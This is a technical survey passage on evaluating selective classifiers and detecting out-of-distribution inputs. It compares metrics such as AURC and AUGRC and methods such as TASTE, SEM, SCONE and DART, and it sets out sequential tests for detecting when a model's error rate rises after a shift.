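A selective classifier is a pair: a classifier $m$ and a confidence score $g$. It returns $m(x)$ if $g(x) \ge \tau$ and abstains otherwise. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the classifier mislabels test input $x_i$ and 0 if not, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For $N$ test inputs,

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau], \qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i \, \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}$$

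Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually risk as well. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower values are better.

Suppose a classifier labels ten inputs, ranked from most to least confident, and gets the sixth, ninth and tenth wrong. The last column shows a variant of the risk, discussed below.

| Inputs accepted | Errors among them | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
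|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.300 | 0.3 |
| Average over all ten levels | | 0.096 | 0.08 |

The AURC is about 0.096.

Jaeger and colleagues prefer AURC to the AUROC for errors because AUROC ignores how many errors the classifier makes. In the example, the seven correct and three wrong labels form 21 pairs, and the correct label ranks higher in 19 of them, an AUROC of 90.5%. If a better classifier also gets the ninth and tenth inputs right, only the error at rank 6 remains, with four correct labels ranked below it, and the AUROC falls to 5/9, or 55.6%. The better system appears much worse because it no longer makes the errors that were easy to catch, but its AURC improves by about a third.

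Some confidence scores require a change in the classifier's training, such as an extra loss term. Each of these scores is then tested on the errors of its own classifier, so a score whose training makes the classifier worse can look good by flagging the extra errors. To test new-class detection, Jaeger and colleagues remove known-class images that the classifier mislabels, so that flagging them neither helps nor hurts a score's result.

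AURC has a defect of its own, which Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, trace to the denominator of selective risk. When the system accepts only one or two inputs, a single error makes the risk enormous. In a list of ten, moving an error from rank 7 to rank 6 adds 0.017 to the AURC, while moving one from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.1. Their replacement divides by all inputs, including rejected ones:

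$$\text{generalized risk}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i \, \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]$$

Selective risk estimates the probability that a prediction is wrong given that the system accepted it, which is what a patient with an accepted prediction wants to know. Generalized risk estimates the probability that a new input will be mislabelled and accepted, which is a silent failure. The AUGRC is the average of generalized risk over coverage, and is 0.08 in the example. Moving an error up one place in the list adds 0.01 to the AUGRC, wherever the error starts.

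AURC and AUGRC can rank systems in opposite orders. For example, two systems might each make ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident, and get seven right. The first has errors at ranks 1, 9 and 10, and the second at ranks 5, 6 and 7. The first ranks the correct prediction above the error in 14 of the 21 possible pairs, against 12 for the second. The second has the better (lower) AURC, 0.197 against 0.324, but the first has the better AUGRC, 0.13 against 0.15.

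Traub and colleagues also show how AUGRC depends on accuracy and ranking:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\cdot a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Here $a$ is accuracy and AUROC is the AUROC for detecting errors. For the ten predictions in the table, the formula gives 0.02 + 0.045 = 0.065. The simple average gave 0.08 because it takes the risk at the end of each step, whereas the formula interpolates between steps. Interpolation also lowers the AURC from 0.096 to 0.081. The difference is negligible with thousands of predictions. At the same accuracy, a perfect ranking would score 0.045 and a random one 0.15, so this ranking achieves most of the possible improvement over random.

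On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found a pair of methods in which the one with lower accuracy and a worse ranking had the better AURC. The other method made 446 errors, but four very confident ones worsened its AURC more than the rest combined. The photographs behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled, so a method may get a better AURC by agreeing with labelling mistakes. Switching to AUGRC changed which of 13 scores ranked in the top three on five of six datasets.

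At any single level of coverage, the two measures rank systems the same way, because generalized risk is selective risk times coverage. They differ only in how much weight each level gets in the average. An owner who plans to answer only the most confident fifth of cases has good reason to care about errors at the highest confidence, which the full AUGRC would understate. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only the relevant range of coverage. If the owner has already chosen a coverage, selective risk at that coverage is the simplest figure to use.

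### Why the top probability is a natural score

Chow's rule needs the probability of the most likely class. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the network's estimate of it, so rejecting inputs with a low MSP amounts to applying Chow's rule with softmax outputs in place of the true probabilities. Averly and Chao add that the network's output is a reasonable guide to misclassification because the network is trained to avoid it. In their tests and in those of Jaeger and colleagues, MSP generally beat newer scores at catching errors on known classes.

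The MSP can rank inputs well without being accurate. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time when it reports 99%, and 80% of the time when it reports 95%. The order is still correct, so the owner can use labelled data to choose a threshold, such as one that leaves 5% errors among accepted inputs. Taking the hospital's 95% threshold directly from Chow's rule does require accurate probabilities, because this network would pass cases it gets wrong one time in ten.

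Rounding can also spoil the ranking, because large networks score the top class so high that its probability rounds to exactly 1 in standard 32-bit arithmetic for many inputs, and the order among those inputs is lost. For one large network on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues raised the AUROC for detecting errors from 85.9% to 94.9% just by computing the softmax in 64 bits.

MSP responds only to differences that the classifier uses. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the pencil drawing and the fox both had the value 4 on the first feature, which separates cats from dogs. With those Gaussian classes in equal proportions, the probability of "cat" at that value is 99.97%. MSP therefore flags neither image, so it correctly accepts the drawing but misses the fox.

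### TASTE: shift weighted by its effect on the model

A score can use the training distribution without flagging every departure from it. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, keep only the part of a shift that moves inputs in directions to which the model's output is sensitive. They take the trained model $f$, reduced to a single output such as the probability of the predicted class, and the density $p$ of the training inputs, and compute

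$$T(x) = \sum_i \big(h_i(x) + t_i(x)\,s_i(x)\big)$$

The sum runs over the parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image. For part $i$, the slope $s_i$ measures how strongly the output responds to a small change there, $h_i$ is the second derivative of the output, and $t_i$ is the slope of $\log p$. Together the $t_i$ point toward more typical inputs. This is a Stein operator, a construction from statistics whose average over data drawn from $p$ is zero. If inputs come from another distribution $q$, the average becomes

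$$-\sum_i \mathbb{E}_q\big[s_i(x)\,u_i(x)\big]$$

Here $u_i$ is the slope of $\log(q/p)$, and together the $u_i$ give the direction in which the data have shifted. If that direction is at right angles to the model's sensitivity everywhere, the sum is zero no matter how large the shift is.

Kozyra and Reinert test this on two standard normal inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, where the quantity to predict is $x_2 - x_1$. For a model that has learned this rule, the operator reduces to $x_1 - x_2$. The operator averages 0 after all the data moves 10 units in the direction where both inputs grow equally, and 14.1 after it moves 10 units in the direction where $x_1$ grows as much as $x_2$ shrinks. Both shifts are equally unlikely under the training density. The small network they trained also made its largest errors along the second direction.

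On real images they proceed as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images, to estimate the slopes $t_i$.
2. Compute the operator for the new input, approximating the second derivatives by random sampling.
3. Subtract the average value on held-out training data, which corrects part of the error in the estimate.
4. Flag the input if the result is further from zero than a chosen share of familiar inputs, or average the results over a batch to test the whole batch.

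For a network that reads handwritten digits, the score stayed near zero when the digits were moved around a padded frame, which did not hurt accuracy, and rose with rotation, which did. Podkopaev and Ramdas's small network, however, failed on digits that had been moved. A score built on $f$ can in principle reflect such differences between models.

However, a model can be sensitive to a shift without making errors. A network that had learned $x_2 - x_1$ exactly would make no mistakes after any shift, but the score along the second direction would still be 14.1, because the correct answer changes along with the model's output. The score can also miss an error. If TASTE were applied to the two features of the cat-and-dog example, the fox would get exactly the same score as a typical cat, because it differs from one only in a feature that the classifier ignores.

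The benchmarks only partly test the main claim. TASTE had the best overall AUROC on CIFAR-10, 63.0% against 57.5% for MSP, but these benchmarks measure how well a score separates altered images from ordinary ones, whether or not the classifier mislabelled them, so a score that correctly ignored harmless changes would do worse. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the second derivatives required too much computation, and TASTE took about 122 milliseconds per image against 6 for MSP. Kozyra and Reinert also concede that they have no simple test of whether the diffusion model's estimate is good enough.

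### Retraining moves the target

A new version of the classifier makes different mistakes, so the detector should flag different inputs. Guérin and colleagues note that a different network has a different scope and therefore a different ideal detector. In the example of 10,000 images, suppose retraining on drawings cuts the errors on new styles from 300 to 75. At least 225 images that should have triggered an alarm before the update should now pass. A threshold tuned to the old model may be wrong for the new one, and an engineer watching the alarm rate can't tell whether the incoming data or the model has changed.

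Supporters reply that the alarm should change with the classifier, since an alarm on drawings is no longer useful once the classifier reads them well. Finding which inputs the new model gets wrong takes only one run over labelled test data, and the model's output already provides the MSP. AURC and AUGRC allow a fair comparison between versions because they count both the errors a new version avoids and those its score catches.

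This reply works only for changes that the labelled data contain. If the test set has no images from the new scanner, rerunning it won't show which of those images the updated model gets wrong. Novelty detection has an advantage here, because the owner can decide that the new scanner is unfamiliar without knowing how any version of the model performs on its images.

### Confident errors

Scores built from the classifier's output have trouble detecting its confident errors. Chow assumed that the noise statistics were known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that with wrong estimates of the class probabilities, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds help if the network is more overconfident about some classes than others, but they don't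 help with the fox, which gets the same probability as a real cat.

More accurate networks are not always better at flagging their own errors either. Averly and Chao found that a network trained with a newer recipe labelled more images correctly than comparable networks but was worse at separating its errors from its correct labels. They suspect that some training techniques make networks overconfident. Guarantees on the error rate also depend on familiar data. Jaeger and colleagues used an algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv that picks the threshold with the highest coverage while keeping the chance of exceeding a chosen error rate small. The error rate stayed within the limit on familiar images but began to exceed it as they corrupted the images more heavily.

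Defenders can answer that these are failures of particular scores, and that likely errors are still the right target. Guérin and colleagues say explicitly that failure detection is a way to evaluate detectors, so a distance score that catches the fox gets credit for that error. Averly and Chao expect that combining MSP with other scores would work better than using either alone. This answer is fair, but it gives the owner a standard without a sure way to meet it. Novelty can at least be defined without reference to errors nobody has seen yet, whereas a failure detector needs some link between what it measures and those errors.

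### The cause of an error

An alarm for likely errors gives the same signal for a blurred dog, a frog when the model has no frog class, and a picture that even people find ambiguous. It would help to retake the first photograph, add a class for the second, and ask another expert about the third. The cause doesn't matter for the immediate decision of whether to use the label, and a person who receives the rejected image can often see what is wrong with it. Not knowing the cause is a bigger problem when nobody looks at individual cases, or when the owner must choose between retraining the model and repairing the software that feeds it.

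Some researchers hope to infer the cause from the scores themselves. In theory, part of a network's uncertainty comes from ambiguous data and part from gaps in what it has learned, and only the second part should rise on new classes. Jaeger and colleagues compared measures meant to isolate each part. The measure of ambiguity did better on familiar data, as expected, but the measure of gaps in learning showed no matching advantage under shift.

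TASTE can show how much each pixel contributes to an image's score, because its operator is a sum over input dimensions. On photographs of manufactured goods with labelled defects, the resulting maps ranked defective pixels above normal ones with an AUROC of 86.8% for textures such as fabric, but only 61.2% for objects. A map can direct an inspector to part of an image, but the inspector still has to work out whether the cause is a defect, a reflection or dirt on the lens.

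## The case for ignoring changes that leave the correct label unchanged

An alarm that goes off only for new classes tells the owner what went wrong, unlike an alarm for likely errors, because the object's class must be missing from the classifier's list. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that detectors should flag only new classes. Developers want a classifier to work beyond its training data, and a detector that rejects known objects because of the lighting or the viewpoint prevents this. In their view, the classifier should label a blurred dog and the detector should not flag it.

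Zhang and colleagues included this target in OpenOOD v1.5 for two reasons. A person sorting pictures of dogs and cars wouldn't call a blurry dog unknown. Systems also usually withhold the labels of flagged inputs, so flagging the blurry dog may well discard a correct label. Another advantage over error detection is that the target stays the same when developers retrain the classifier, because it depends only on the list of classes.

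Under this view, errors on known classes (700 of the 10,000 images in the earlier example) are left to the classifier, and better training is the way to reduce them. How well this works depends on how well the classifier already handles new styles.

### Removing style from the score

Yang, Zhou and Liu sort test images into four groups: familiar images, known classes in a new style, new classes that look similar to the training data, and new classes that look very different. In one of their benchmarks, a small network learns to read handwritten digits. The known classes in a new style are postal digits and photographed house numbers. The similar new classes are letters and pictures of clothing, and the very different ones include textures and photographs of scenes. In the classic test, a detector has to separate the new classes only from the handwritten digits. In the full-spectrum test,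 the postal digits and house numbers also count as normal.

Their own score, SEM, tries to measure how unusual an image's content is after allowing for its style. Write $x$ for the network's features, $x_s$ for the part that reflects content and $x_n$ for the part that reflects style. If the two parts are independent, $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$, and therefore

$$\text{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log \frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)}$$

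The detector computes this as follows:

1. Take the responses of the network's first layer, and record the mean and standard deviation of each channel across the image. These numbers describe style and serve as $x_n$.
2. Take the features of the last layer as $x$. They contain both content and style.
3. Fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to each set of numbers, using the training images.
4. For a new image, subtract the log density of its style from the log density of its features, and flag the image if the result is low.

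The method also fine-tunes the network before fitting the final mixtures, so that the style numbers of training images lie close together and those of artificially altered copies lie further away.

The subtraction can separate the pencil drawing of a cat from the photograph of a fox, which tied under both distance scores. Each had a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9, so under a Gaussian model each has a log density 4.5 below the peak. Suppose the log density of the drawing's style is 4 below its own peak, because pencil lines are rare in the training data, and that of the photograph's style is 0.5 below. Subtracting the style term gives the drawing a score of −0.5 and the photograph −4, so a threshold of −2 passes the drawing and flags the photograph. However, a pencil drawing of a fox might also pass, because subtracting its style term could cancel the evidence that it shows a fox.

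The results show both effects. The figures are AUROCs in percent, and the last column is for a score that uses only the style numbers.

| New-class images | MSP, classic | MSP, full-spectrum | SEM, classic | SEM, full-spectrum | Style alone, classic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 88.8 | 32.5 | 99.5 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| Clothing | 99.4 | 39.7 | 95.0 | 80.2 | 99.9 |
| Textures | 99.3 | 64.3 | 77.3 | 74.5 | 99.9 |
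| Scenes | 98.2 | 50.2 | 93.8 | 67.6 | 100.0 |

MSP's 32.5% on letters is far below chance, but some of that may be reasonable. A small network trained only on handwriting probably misreads many house numbers, so its low confidence on them would correctly warn of errors, even though it falsely signals a new class.

The style-only score is almost perfect on the classic test, so a detector could pass that test without using the content of the images. This is the best evidence that older benchmarks rewarded detecting style rather than content. The evidence that subtracting style works is weaker. In the full-spectrum test, the density of the last-layer features alone reached an average AUROC of 87.3% on letters and clothing, and subtracting style raised it only to 88.5%. On the very different images, subtracting style raised the average from 60.8% to 69.7%, but style alone reached 72.6%.

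SEM did best on a medical benchmark. The network learned to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one collection, and chest X-rays from two other sources also counted as normal. The similar new classes were CT scans and hand X-rays, on which MSP averaged 21.7%, the Mahalanobis score 80.0% and SEM 97.2%. On the very different images, such as textures and everyday objects, SEM and the Mahalanobis score were about equal, at 81.7% and 82.4%.

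### The loss on large benchmarks

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They added corrupted photographs, pictures in other styles and a newly collected version of the test set to the normal images. Most detectors' AUROC on new classes similar to the normal ones fell by more than ten points. MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on these classes, and from 85.2% to 72.3% on very different ones. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, lost the least on the similar classes and overtook MSP, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%.

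Training on varied images also helped. AugMix, which trains a classifier on mixtures of altered copies of each image, raised MSP's AUROC from 60.8% to 63.1% in the full-spectrum test. It also improved SHE, a score that compares an input's features with patterns stored from the training data. SHE's AUROC rose from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result on similar new classes, but barely changed on very different classes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on altered copies leads the network to rely more on what an object is and less on incidental features that new objects may share.

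The same experiments also show a problem with leaving known classes to the classifier. The network labelled 76.2% of the ordinary test images correctly, but only 54.4% of the enlarged set. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept the whole enlarged set, because every image in it belongs to a known class, and nearly half the accepted labels would be wrong. AugMix raised accuracy on the enlarged set to 57.5%. An owner with this classifier would need some other safeguard against errors on known classes, however good the new-class detector is. Some of the images may also be so degraded that no classifier could label them.

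### Training on both kinds of shift

A developer can also teach the network the difference between new styles and new classes. Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, do this with unlabelled images from the place where the model already runs. They treat these "wild" images as a mixture of familiar images, known classes under a covariate shift and new classes:

$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1 - \pi_c - \pi_s)\,P_{\text{in}} + \pi_c\,P_{\text{covariate}} + \pi_s\,P_{\text{semantic}}$$

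Nobody knows which image belongs to which group. The method, SCONE, relies on a quantity called energy, which it computes from the classifier's outputs $z_1, \dots, z_C$:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}$$

Energy is low when at least one class has a high output, and the detector flags an input when its energy is above zero.

An earlier method, WOODS, trains the network to give as many wild images as possible a positive energy, while keeping most training images below zero and classifying them accurately. This works if every wild image is either familiar or from a new class. If some are snowy photographs of known cars, training pushes their energy above zero too, since they have no labels identifying them as cars. Their class outputs all fall, and the classifier starts to mislabel them.

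SCONE adds a margin by requiring most training images to have energy below a negative number $\eta$, not just below zero. To meet this requirement, the network must raise the correct class outputs of the training images. This also raises the outputs, and so lowers the energy, of images with similar features, such as the snowy cars. The training still pushes the energy of wild images up, but Bai and colleagues expect the margin to have the stronger effect because it is a strict constraint, while raising the energy of wild images is only an objective.

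With two classes, the margin needed can be worked out. Let $d(x)$ be the difference between the two outputs, so that the classifier picks the first class when $d$ is positive. Bai and colleagues set the outputs to $d/2$ and $-d/2$, which makes the energy $-\log(e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2})$. They assume that every shifted image lies within a distance $\delta$ of a training image of the same class, and that $d$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. A shift can then change $d$ by at most $L\delta$, so the label stays correct if $d$ was further than that from zero, which requires

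$$\eta < -\log\left(e^{L\delta/2} + e^{-L\delta/2}\right)$$

If $L\delta = 2$, the margin must be below about −1.13. The guarantee covers only labels. In this simplified model, the energy never rises above −0.69, so the detector would never flag anything. The argument therefore doesn't show that new classes remain detectable.

In a test with handwritten digits, 30% of the wild images were corrupted digits and 40% were clothing. SCONE labelled 96.5% of the corrupted digits correctly, against 88.1% for WOODS, and accepted fewer clothing images at the usual threshold (0.017% against 0.194%). On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was 84.7% with SCONE and 52.8% with WOODS. WOODS is a weak baseline, though, because its training lowers accuracy on shifted images. SCONE also needs wild images that contain the shifts it will meet later, so images that a car maker collects in summer would not prepare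 it for snow.

### Following a moving reference

A detector can instead adapt while it runs. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a stream of images in which conditions change for every input at once. When fog comes down, known cars and unknown vehicles both become foggy, so clear training images are no longer a good reference for scoring them. Lee, Yang and colleagues found that the two groups usually still differ from each other, and that a single direction in the network's features separates them fairly well, although that direction moves as conditions change.

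DART follows this direction by keeping two reference points, or prototypes, one for known classes and one for new ones. It leaves the network fixed and uses no labels or training data.

1. Compute MSP for the first batch of images, and split the batch into a high group and a low group. The cut-off is the one that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible (Otsu's method).
2. Average the features of each group. The high group gives the known prototype and the low group the new prototype.
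3. For each image in the next batch, measure its distance $a$ to the known prototype and $b$ to the new one, and compute the score $b/(a+b)$. An image at distance 2 from the known prototype and 6 from the new one scores 0.75.
4. Split the batch by this score, again with Otsu's method, and discard images unusually far from their own prototype.
5. Average the remaining images in each group and move each prototype a fifth of the way towards its new average.
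6. Every tenth batch, check whether the prototypes have changed places by comparing them with the average of the high-MSP images, and swap them if they have.

The detector does this separately for several layers and averages the scores, because different shifts affect different layers. Gaussian noise mostly spoiled the separation in deep layers, while defocus blur spoiled it in early ones. Across 15 types of corruption, averaging gave better and steadier results than the best single layer.

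The table gives average AUROCs in percent over five sets of new classes. In the corrupted columns, Lee, Yang and colleagues applied the strongest level of each corruption to both known and new classes. OODD is a 2025 method that also updates its representation of new classes as it runs, but keeps that of known classes fixed.

| Score | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
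|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 86.9 | 72.8 | 75.3 | 61.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 80.6 | 26.3 | 70.0 | 59.2 |
| Nearest neighbour | 75.9 | 37.8 | 81.2 | 65.4 |
| OODD | 86.9 | 73.7 | 91.9 | 83.6 |
| DART | 96.1 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 77.7 |

The losses that Zhang and colleagues measured in 2023 thus persist in 2026 for scores with a fixed reference, and on ImageNet the distance scores have the largest losses. DART does much better there but does worse than OODD on CIFAR-100. Its prototypes take up only 0.04 megabytes, while the nearest-neighbour score stores about 10 gigabytes of training features for ImageNet.

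These results depend on having many images from new classes. In the main tests, half the images in every batch were new. When Lee, Yang and colleagues varied the share in one ImageNet test, the AUROC was 96.5% with half the images new, 93.9% with a fifth and 70.3% with a tenth. When they started with five evenly mixed batches and updated the prototypes more slowly, the AUROC was 96.2% with a tenth and 89.2% with a hundredth. An owner would have to build those first batches from images collected in advance, which means guessing what the new classes will look like. A stream with no new classes would also be a problem, because Otsu's method would still split every batch in two and both prototypes would come from known images.

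DART also assumes that known and new images undergo a similar shift. When Lee, Yang and colleagues corrupted known images at the strongest level and new ones at the mildest, the AUROC was 0.29%, which means DART ranked the images almost perfectly in reverse. They suspect that the badly corrupted known images had lower MSPs than the lightly corrupted new ones, so the check in step 6 did not swap the prototypes back. They consider this mismatch unlikely for a camera that records everything in the same weather. It seems more plausible for a hospital that receives images of known diseases from an old scanner and images of a new disease from a modern one.

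### Normal data without classes

The same rule applies to a detector without a classifier. For example, a detector that monitors the sound of a pump should ignore a new microphone but flag a worn bearing. *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift* (2023) reports that existing detectors can flag shifted normal examples as anomalies, and that simply applying methods for robust classifiers doesn't solve the problem. Its method, generalized normality learning, trains the network to represent normal examples the same way across conditions. *Red PANDA* (2022) describes the approach as removing nuisance factors, meaning differences the detector's owner doesn't care about.

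The difficulty is that training data for an anomaly detector contain no anomalies, so the developer of the pump detector can't check that faults remain distinguishable after the network has learned to ignore the microphone. A developer who trains a robust classifier can make this kind of check, for example by testing whether the network still separates dogs from cats after learning to ignore brightness. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) notes that earlier related methods assumed access to all classes during training, and proposes a training penalty for the case where only normal data exist. The penalty enforces a condition that any such invariant representation must satisfy, but the condition may not be sufficient, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the detector will ignore the nuisance.

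Removing a nuisance variable can also remove evidence of a fault. If cold oil and a worn bearing both raise a pump's pitch, a detector that ignores pitch to avoid false alarms in cold weather will miss the worn bearing unless the wear also changes something else in the sound.

### What robustness costs

The main objection to this approach is that a detector that reacts less to new styles will also react less to new classes. SEM's results give this some support. On the classic test, SEM separated textures from handwritten digits with an AUROC of 77.3%, against 99.3% for MSP. A photograph of bark differs from a handwritten digit in style as well as content, and SEM discounts the style. Where new classes usually also differ in style, this discards useful evidence.

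Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, studied how training for new-class detection harms classification. They compared a plain classifier using MSP with six methods that train for detection, including WOODS and SCONE. Under covariate shift, all six made more errors on known classes than the plain classifier, and with some methods accuracy fell by about 15% after even slight noise. SCONE repairs much of the damage that WOODS does, but in this comparison it was still less accurate than ordinary training. Li, Lu and colleagues found similar damage from outlier exposure.

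Zhang, Feng and colleagues explain the damage with a theorem. Many methods train a classifier with $K$ classes to give each class the probability $1/K$ on examples of new classes, so that its MSP there is low. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss that measures how far it is from doing so. Its smallest possible value is $\log K$. The theorem states

$$\text{GError}_{\text{shifted}}(f) \;\ge\; C - \sqrt{2}\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\mathcal{L}(f)] - \log K\big)^{1/2} - 2d$$

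The left side is the classifier's average cross-entropy loss on shifted images of known classes, where the loss on each image is $-\log$ of the probability the classifier gives the correct class. $C$ is a constant that depends on the data and the family of networks. The distance $d$ measures how differently the networks in that family can behave on the shifted images and on images of new classes. For any two networks, we can compute how much their predicted probabilities disagree on average on the shifted images, minus the same average on the new classes, and $d$ is the largest such difference over all pairs.

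As training pushes $\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\mathcal{L}]$ toward $\log K$, the middle term goes to zero and the lower bound on the loss for shifted images rises. If no network in the family can distinguish blurred dogs from unknown animals, a network that assigns equal probability to every class for the animals must do the same for the dogs. With ten classes, this gives a loss of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$, compared with 0.05 for an image whose correct class gets 95%.

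The theorem doesn't establish that the trade-off is unavoidable, partly because it limits the loss, and a classifier can have a high loss while its labels are right. If a classifier gives a picture of a dog 30% for "dog" and less for each other class, the loss is 1.2 but the label is correct. The measured fall in accuracy, not the theorem, shows that labels get worse.

Second, the limit is only informative when $d$ is small. Zhang, Feng and colleagues think it usually is, because new classes are so varied that some will resemble known ones. DART's results suggest otherwise for many datasets. If one direction in the features separates shifted known images from new ones, two classifiers built on those features can agree on the new images and disagree on the known ones, which puts $d$ close to its maximum of 1. A small $d$ is more plausible when the new classes resemble known ones. On ImageNet-O,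 whose unfamiliar objects are about as visually complex as ImageNet's own, DART reached an AUROC of only 66.6% under corruption.

Third, the theorem concerns classifiers that signal a new class through their own label probabilities. A detector that computes a separate number can avoid the conflict. DART leaves the classifier unchanged, so the labels on shifted images stay the same. Decoupled Uncertainty Learning, by Zhang, Feng and colleagues, applies the same principle in training. It uses separate kinds of uncertainty to detect new classes and to classify shifted images, and they report that it matches the best detectors without losing accuracy under shift. AugMix is also evidence against a fixed trade-off, since it improved both accuracy on known classes and detection of similar new ones.

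Ignoring harmless shifts may still cause a detector to miss some new objects in practice, and whether that is acceptable depends on how common harmless shifts are. Suppose a sensitive detector flags 80% of new-class images, 60% of known classes in a new style and 5% of familiar images, while a robust one flags 65%, 10% and 5%. On the 10,000 images of the earlier example, the sensitive detector raises 1,700 alarms and catches 400 of the 500 new objects. The robust one raises 875 alarms and catches 325, which is 825 fewer alarms but 75 more missed objects. If only 100 images had the new style instead of 1,500, and the other 1,400 were familiar, the robust detector would still miss 75 more objects but raise only 125 fewer alarms.

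## The case for an alarm only when overall performance falls

An owner can't tell from alarms on single inputs whether to keep the model in use. In the example of 10,000 images, the sensitive detector raised 1,700 alarms and the robust one 875, yet the classifier's error rate was 12% either way. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose monitoring the error rate itself. They want warnings to catch harmful shifts and ignore benign ones, because an unnecessary alarm causes delays and makes the model more expensive to run. They also want owners to be able to check the results as often as they like without making a false alarm more likely.

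They argue that the type of shift is the wrong basis for an alarm because real changes often fit no standard type. Flu becomes more common in flu season, for example, and a mutation or a partly effective vaccine may change its symptoms at the same time. Their monitor therefore only signals when the owner should consider retraining or re-evaluating the model, without trying to identify what changed.

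### The test and its alarm rule

The monitor tests the hypothesis that any shift is benign. With the old risk $R_S$, the new risk $R_T$ and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ from the definition of harmful shift, this is

$$H_0: R_T(f) \le R_S(f) + \varepsilon$$

The alternative, $H_1$, is that the shift is harmful.

The risk is the average of a loss that the owner chooses. It can be the plain error rate, or a hospital can count a missed fracture as 1 and an unnecessary second look as 0.1. The loss must have an upper limit, because otherwise a few rare, large losses could dominate the average without appearing in any sample. The owner can also set the alarm threshold as a proportion of the old risk or as a fixed value such as 80% accuracy. A proportional threshold suits accurate models, because a tolerance of five points would let a 2% error rate more than triple before any alarm.

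Nobody observes either risk directly, so the monitor works with bounds:

1. Before deployment, compute the model's average loss on held-out labelled data, and add a margin to get an upper bound $U_S$ on the old risk.
2. After deployment, whenever the correct label for an input becomes known, update the average loss and subtract a margin to get a lower bound $L_t$ on the new risk after $t$ labels.
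3. Raise the alarm as soon as $L_t > U_S + \varepsilon$.

The probability that $U_S$ is too low is at most $\delta_S$, and the probability that $L_t$ is ever too high is at most $\delta_T$. A false alarm requires at least one of these mistakes, so if the shift is benign, the probability that the alarm ever sounds is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$. This bound holds for every benign shift, however different the new inputs look.

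### How many labels the test needs

Suppose the old error rate is 10%, the tolerance is five points and the new error rate is 20%. The owner takes the 10% as known and tests once, allowing a 5% chance of a false alarm. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of limited quantities, gives the margin for $n$ labelled outcomes:

$$w = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2n}}$$

With 600 outcomes the margin is 5.0 points, so the alarm sounds if the observed error rate exceeds 15 + 5 = 20%. Since the true rate is also 20%, the alarm sounds only about half the time. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,400 outcomes.

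The number of outcomes needed grows quickly as the harm shrinks. If the new error rate were 16%, just one point above the limit, the owner would need about 15,000 outcomes for the same even chance. Uncertainty about the old error rate also increases the number needed. If the owner estimates the old error rate of 10% from 10,000 held-out examples and divides the 5% allowance equally between the two bounds, the earlier figure of 600 rises to about 1,400.

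### Checking more than once

The 5% allowance for false alarms applies to one test at a sample size fixed in advance. Suppose the error rate is exactly at the limit, and every week the owner runs a new test on that week's outcomes with a 5% chance of a false alarm. After 20 weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If the owner instead tests all the outcomes so far each week, the tests share most of their data, so the chance rises more slowly, but it still rises with every test.

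The simplest repair divides the 5% among the checks. The first check can get half, the second a sixth, and the $k$-th $1/(k(k+1))$, so that the shares add up to one. If the owner checks after every 100 outcomes, the sixth check comes at 600 outcomes, and its margin is 7.5 points instead of 5.0. The margin doesn't fall to five points until 1,800 outcomes, three times as many as a single test needs. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider this repair too cautious because it doesn't account for how much data successive checks share.

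An alarm for falling performance can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that are all correct together with a stated probability, however long the series runs. One way to build a confidence sequence resembles betting. To test whether the error rate is at most 15%, the detector's owner starts an account at 1 and multiplies it by 1.34 after every error and by 0.94 after every correct label. At an error rate of exactly 15%, the average multiplier is 0.15 × 1.34 + 0.85 × 0.94 = 1, so the account has no tendency to grow, and its probability of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The owner can check the account after every outcome and raise the alarm when it reaches 20. At an error rate of 20%, the account typically grows by 0.9% per outcome and reaches 20 after about 330 outcomes.

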